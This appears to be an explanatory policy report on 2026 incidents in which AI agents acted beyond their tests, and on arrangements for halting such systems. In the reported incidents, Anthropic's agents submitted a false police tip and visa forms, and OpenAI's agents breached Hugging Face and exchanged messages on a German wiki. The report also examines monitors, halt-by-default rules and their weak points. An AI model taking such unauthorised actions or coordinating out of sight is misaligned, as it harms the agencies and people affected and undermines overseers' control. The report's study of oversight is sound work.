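On 9 October Anthropic disclosed more incidents. In one, on 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports that the website's records showed the tip marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it to the police.

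In a separate incident, Anthropic's agents submitted forms to another government website when they should have stopped before submitting them. Two people told The New York Times, in an article Willison quoted, that the forms were 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's site. The department did not process them. Anthropic informed each agency involved and briefed the White House.

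The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, reports their angry complaint that the company had not informed them for months. The Business Times (October 2026), in "Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...", quoted the police calling the delay "unacceptable" and put the time taken to detect and report the tip at two months, though it was nearly twelve weeks counting from the day of the tip.

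Anthropic's staff may have been unaware of the tip for most of this delay, or they may have found it early, known what had happened, and chosen to wait before telling the police. The dates of the tip and the notification do not show how much each contributed.

Nobody in this incident appears to have relied on another organisation to stop the model. Anthropic had deliberately let it use live websites, so no outside partner was responsible for keeping it offline. If staff relied on anything, it was probably the model's training and instructions. The tip went no further than the website's records, but Anthropic had no control over how the site handled tips and no reason to expect it would stop this one.

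Anthropic could have prevented the tip, as the police implied in their statement, which called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as it announced in "Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use" (October 2026).

### What outside investigators could examine

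OpenAI's report describes what its agents did in far more detail than what its staff were thinking. It gives no reason for the advice on 27 June and does not identify who could have overruled it. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company also left out the instructions it had given the agents. Those instructions could help show what OpenAI's staff thought, since Anthropic's instructions are the best evidence that its own staff thought the test machines were offline.

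The outside investigators could not fill these gaps. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one two-day visit, but invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out that their data was incomplete.

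OpenAI limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded what a team had noticed in May. The period included the advice on 27 June and the restart on 7 July, but the investigators' questions were about the agents' behaviour, and their remit excluded OpenAI's own investigation and planned improvements. They also did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The dates on which OpenAI's staff noticed or decided something therefore come mostly from the company's own account.

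OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the report notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also admits that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. METR stands by its findings, which are detailed and often unflattering to OpenAI's models. But it did not examine how staff handled the warnings, and someone who has heard only that independent experts investigated the incident could easily think it did.

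Anthropic has agreed to a broader inquiry by METR. METR has eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can agree to extend, and it can see records from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees are free to share confidential information with it. This access should let METR ask what the misunderstanding with Irregular was and who was responsible for checking the connection. METR does not appear to have published its findings yet.

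Outside researchers, rather than formal investigations, brought some incidents to light. In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks about agents that had taken over a German wiki. Willison's list credits four outside researchers with discovering the agents' messages there. Three of them later reported another attack, on the software distribution service RubyGems in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Regulators who expected OpenAI to tell them about such incidents would have overestimated how much information they were getting.

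Public authorities may be able to get answers that METR could not. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states have asked the company to preserve its internal documents. The European Commission is also planning an investigation. If messages from 27 June survive, they could show whether the on-call staff thought the activity was harmless, felt unable to stop the test, or expected someone else to stop it.

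## Arrangements that could correct the misperception

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated a warning sign and advised that the test could continue, and nobody overruled them. A different arrangement might have changed the outcome by making clear who could halt the test, by halting it unless the staff could show it was harmless, or by letting a worried colleague take the matter further. Organisations have tried versions of all three, mostly outside AI. These arrangements correct different beliefs, and a few reduce the danger without correcting any.

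### Publishing who can stop what

People who are wrong about who can stop a system could look it up if organisations published it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

1. Who on the inside can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
2. Which outsiders check that decision, and what power do they have if they disagree?
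3. What will happen once AI develops new AI too fast for people to check it?

An acceptable answer names who owns the decision, gives a starting date, includes a number that others can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or has tested in front of independent observers. A lab that has never stopped anything can pass by admitting it. An answer such as "We have a rigorous review process" would fail. For example, a lab might pass by saying that its head of testing has been able to halt any test since 1 March, that staff have challenged 40 decisions and changed six, and that a halt took 22 minutes in a drill that outsiders watched. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of changed decisions is more informative than the number of stops, because frequent stops could mean either careful supervision or careless work beforehand.

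A lab could adopt two of the three measures without anyone's permission. One is a record, written before each important decision, of who supplied the evidence, who objected, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. The public would see a summary that named the decision owner and anyone who overrode a warning, but not the person who raised it. The other is an entry for each AI agent that lists its owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which the agent stops unless someone renews it. An employee who assumed that someone senior had approved an agent could then check.

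The other measure is to publish how long each new model took to build, how long an independent team took to check it, and a rule about which checks must be finished before the next step. This could correct the belief that checking keeps pace with development. It would not show that a model is safe, because a long review can still be done poorly.

There is little evidence that these arrangements work. Rosenbacke and colleagues list fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to flight recorders, but call them illustrations rather than evidence. Three of the four authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

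Listing the names and titles of the people who can order a stop would mainly correct mistaken beliefs about authority. Mistakes about information and time were more common in the accidents. A drill could correct those too, provided it starts with the first odd log entry rather than the order to stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect most labs to publish fluent statements that nobody can check, and investors to conclude that someone has dealt with the problem. If so, publication would widen the belief gap.

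### Asking each team before going ahead

Before a rocket launch, the launch director asks each station in turn whether it is "go" or "no-go". A single "no-go" holds the rocket, so an objector does not have to persuade anyone else. Because every station must answer, the poll also keeps people from mistaking silence for consent. On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, a manager asked everyone on the call whether they disagreed, and nobody spoke. The engineer Roger Boisjoly might have objected if the manager had asked him by name.

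NASA polled its launch stations the morning after Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, and still launched. The poll did not include those engineers, and the officials in charge had not heard about their objection. A poll before OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July would have helped only if it had included the team that saw agents exchanging messages in May.

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist includes a similar pause before the first incision, so that team members can introduce themselves and raise concerns. Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals in different countries introduced the checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant change in deaths after hospitals across Ontario adopted it. Perhaps the volunteer hospitals in the first study used the pause to talk, while some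 teams in Ontario just read out the list.

### Making a halt the default

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. Automated monitors examine a model's written reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment themselves. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot prove within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

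A test normally continues until somebody acts, so each person can leave the decision to a colleague. Under the new rule, uncertainty leads to a pause, and anyone who wants the test to continue has to show why it should. Somebody still has to respond to the alert, so OpenAI is building a system that ends a test automatically if nobody does. Once that works, the test would stop even if staff were wrong about who else was dealing with the alert. Trains have long had a similar device, the dead man's handle, which stops the train if the driver lets go.

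The rule might not have stopped the test on 27 June. The staff knew the activity was real, so they should have paused, but they might still have dismissed it as normal for a hacking test.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart. It is developing a tool that finds and halts every test of a given kind across the company. Such a tool might have caught the model version that staff overlooked until 29 July. In August these were still plans and referred to teams rather than named people. OpenAI does not appear to have published how often staff have paused anything under the 30-minute rule, so outsiders can't yet tell whether staff follow it.

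The rule is most likely to fail because of false alarms. If staff receive 20 alerts a week and one in a hundred is real, they will see a real one about every five weeks and get into the habit of dismissing them. The rule also depends on a monitor detecting something, so it would not have helped Anthropic, which was not monitoring its tests at Irregular in real time. Pausing a system in use is also riskier than pausing a test, because stopping an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records could itself do harm.

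### The cord that any worker can pull

Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord, known as the andon cord, to signal a fault, and nobody may punish them for it. The cord lights a sign and calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the two of them cannot fix the problem before the car reaches the end of that section. Oil rigs and nuclear plants have a similar rule, called stop-work authority, which American regulations now require on offshore platforms. Such rules correct the belief that stopping is somebody else's job, and they also address the fear of punishment.

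According to press reports in the 2000s, workers pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, but only twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. The reports attributed the difference to mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. Toyota's workers may also pull the cord more often because doing so usually brings help with little lost time.

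Every worker on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had the right to stop a job, but nobody stopped the work in time to prevent the explosion that killed 11 people in April 2010. In a confidential survey a few weeks earlier, which The New York Times later reported, only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. Others may hold back because they need to get the work done. Weber and colleagues (2018) titled their study of stop-work policies *"We can stop work, but then nothing gets done"*. Havinga and colleagues (2021) argue that workers rarely face a plain choice between stopping and carrying on, because they usually look for another way to do the job.

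A lab could copy Toyota's design by giving every researcher a button that pages a named person and pauses the test after ten minutes unless that person explains why it should continue. Pressing the button would be a request for help, which is easier for a junior employee than overruling a senior colleague. The lab could also count how often people press it, and managers would have good reason to ask why if nobody had done so in a year.

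### Telling people what their colleagues think

Pluralistic ignorance should be easy to correct, because someone can measure people's private views and publish them. Schroeder and Prentice (1998) tried this with 143 new students at Princeton. Some discussed evidence that students overestimate how comfortable their peers are with drinking, and others discussed how to make responsible decisions. Four to six months later, the first group reported drinking less than the second. The results suggest that discussing the evidence weakened the social pressure to drink.

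Later campaigns relied mostly on posters and leaflets and had mixed results. Wechsler and colleagues (2003) compared 37 American colleges that ran such campaigns with 61 that did not and found no reduction in drinking. DeJong and colleagues found a benefit in a randomised trial at 18 colleges in 2006, but not when they repeated it at 14 others. Foxcroft and colleagues reviewed 70 trials in 2015 and concluded that any benefit was too small to matter in practice.

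An experiment in Saudi Arabia was more successful. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) found that most young married men in Riyadh supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. Of the men who were told how many others in their session supported it, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of those who were not told. These men learned about people in the same room and could act at once in private, whereas a student who reads a poster may doubt the figure and has to turn down a drink in front of friends.

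This suggests that a lab should poll teams separately, have an outside body count the answers, and give people something they can do straight away, such as requesting a review. The results might discourage people, though. Schultz and colleagues (2007) told Californian households how much electricity their neighbours used, and those that had used less than average began to use more. Similarly, a researcher who thinks half the team would support a halt may give up on the idea after learning that only a tenth would.

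Polling colleagues about their worries also fails to correct mistaken beliefs about who could halt the system. A team could learn that everyone is alarmed and still expect the board to step in. Whoever runs the poll should therefore also ask who colleagues think could halt the system, and publish the correct answer next to the results.

### Promising to stop if others do

Someone who knows that colleagues are worried may still not want to act first. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge under which researchers would stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough employees of every frontier lab had signed. It leaves open how many months the pause would last and how many employees would have to sign.

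An organiser would first survey lab staff on which version they would accept. A secure website would then verify where each signer works, keep the names secret and show a running total for each company under a label such as "Org. A". It would publish the names only if every lab reached the threshold. Signers could then take leave, walk out, or go to work and do only safety research.

The pledge corrects the belief that nobody else is willing to stop, but it doesn't help people who think the government can halt a dangerous model, because they have little reason to sign.

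Nobody has tried such a pledge in AI. The Free State Project, an American libertarian movement, ran a similar one in which people promised to move to New Hampshire once 20,000 had signed. It reached that number in 2016, but moving was much harder than signing, and most signers had not moved five years later.

AI researchers could lose their jobs, and those on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Staff at Chinese labs might attract government attention. According to the proposal, there is no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Its suggested list of seven companies includes Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, and too few signatures at any one of them would release everyone else who signed. One commenter thought a walkout might achieve little if progress depends more on computing power than on researchers.

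Companies could make conditional promises of their own. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which developers pause when a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities and resume only once they meet safety thresholds. The scheme has four versions: developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, have a single auditor test all their models and pause if any model fails, or pause because the law requires it. With a shared auditor, no lab would have to guess whether its rivals had seen the same danger. But a mistake by that auditor would affect every lab at once, as the mistake over Irregular's machines did.

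### Taking a warning outside

Directors and officials often assume they would hear about a serious danger. Whistleblower protection can make that assumption more accurate by giving frightened employees a safer way to tell them.

California's law, as published on FindLaw, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give whoever made the report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those the report accuses. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Frontier developers must also tell these employees about their rights, which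 should help those who don't know where to report.

The protection has large gaps. San Francisco Public Press reports that early drafts covered contractors and board members, but the final version protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, finds it unclear who that includes. Outside evaluators have no protection. All employees can report breaches of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own safety framework. A company that retaliates against them risks a state fine of only $10,000, although they can also sue. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that ambiguities in the law will make lawsuits long and expensive.

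If an OpenAI engineer had reported the agents' message board to the attorney general in June, they would have struggled to show reasonable cause to believe it posed a catastrophic risk. No harm had yet occurred, and the Californian law defines such a risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would help more. It covers reports of any "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. Bullock and Arnold (2025) write in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the Act would bar companies from using contracts to make employees give up its protections, but would probably not protect someone who went to the press or reported a highly speculative danger. In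 June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, this time including contractors. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, consider the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. Koch also runs AIWI, which campaigns for such laws.

A general EU directive passed in 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the AI Act adds protection for people who work with AI companies, and the EU launched a secure reporting tool for them in November 2025.

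| Law | What it covers | Could the authorities who receive a report halt a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic risks, and breaches of the law | No |
| European Union | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Yes, on the European market |
| Proposed US federal act | Substantial and specific dangers, even if legal | No general power |

The last column shows that a report can go to an official who has little power to act on it. LawAI notes that in California even the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. An employee who reports a danger and then stops worrying because the state knows about it may be making a new mistake about who can stop it.

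Internal reports to the board reach people who can order a halt, but they may arrive too late. OpenAI's incident lasted less than eight weeks from the first observation to the end of the tests, so all of it could fall between two quarterly reports.

Companies could help by publishing their whistleblowing policies. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the eight AI companies it reviewed, had published its policy. In December, Transformer reported that Anthropic was about to do the same. Transformer also criticised OpenAI for routing reports through its legal team, which would have to defend the company in any resulting dispute.

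A published policy does not show what happens to reports. AIWI's *AI Companies* lists no AI company that publishes the number of reports it receives and their outcomes, although 54 per cent of the 70 Dutch firms in one study publish some statistics. It also cites research on nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer fines and lawsuits. This does not prove that reporting prevents fines and lawsuits, because well-run companies may attract more reports, but it suggests that a low number of reports should not reassure a board.

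### Evaluators who can say stop

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let external evaluators work inside their labs. This should correct false beliefs about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, but it does not give the evaluators the power to stop anything the lab does.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but Rosenbacke and colleagues identify three features that its plan lacks. The bank cannot cut off a supervisor's pay after a disagreement, the supervisor can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and it can ultimately take action such as freezing a product. They propose giving the same features to an independent team inside each lab. All the labs would pay into a common fund for these teams. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. The supervisor could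 halt only actions on a short, published list, including very large training runs, the release of highly capable models, and letting agents operate outside a test environment.

There is good evidence that it matters who pays an auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran an experiment with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone recheck a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory that should have failed, and their factories polluted less. Honest reports could have consequences in Gujarat because the state regulator had the power to close factories, but an honest report about an AI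 model may have none if nobody outside the lab can act on it.

Supervisors with strong powers may not use them. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took some action, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want supervisors to record when they decide not to act, as well as when they order a stop. They also warn that a lab could write the list of actions so narrowly that the supervisor never has a reason to intervene, or could withdraw from the contract when a stop would be expensive.

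### One more party to rely on

The main objection to these checks is that each new checker gives everyone else another reason to relax. Suppose a lab's safety team catches 90 per cent of dangerous faults. The lab then brings in a supervisor who catches half of all such faults, and the team slackens until it catches only 80 per cent. If the two work independently, they still catch 90 per cent between them, so the supervisor has added nothing. If the supervisor can only advise and managers ignore the advice, the share of faults caught falls to 80 per cent.

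An automatic stop largely avoids this problem because it takes effect even if everyone is waiting for somebody else to act. People could still become less careful, though, because they trust the monitor that triggers it. Two other arrangements avoid the problem by adding no new checker for people to rely on. One is to get better information to someone who can already stop the system, as the US Air Force did with new radios after the helicopter shootdown. The other is to name one decision owner for each test, with a deputy who takes over only when the owner is away.

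A lab that adds a checker could publish what the checker will not look at and cannot stop. For example, it could state that evaluators see a model's test results but never its live activity, and that they have no right to halt the model. Staff would then have less reason to relax than if they were told only that "independent experts" had arrived. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that someone would also have to check the checkers, and that no checker would be the last.

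Labs could also keep people alert by planting faults for them to find. In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people looking for an object in cluttered images missed it 7 per cent of the time when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent of the time when only one in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A lab could plant staged incidents among its alerts and measure how often each team catches them, which would also show how far the other teams can safely rely on it. To prevent staff from dismissing a real alert as a drill, the lab would have to require them to pause the test before finding out whether the incident was staged.
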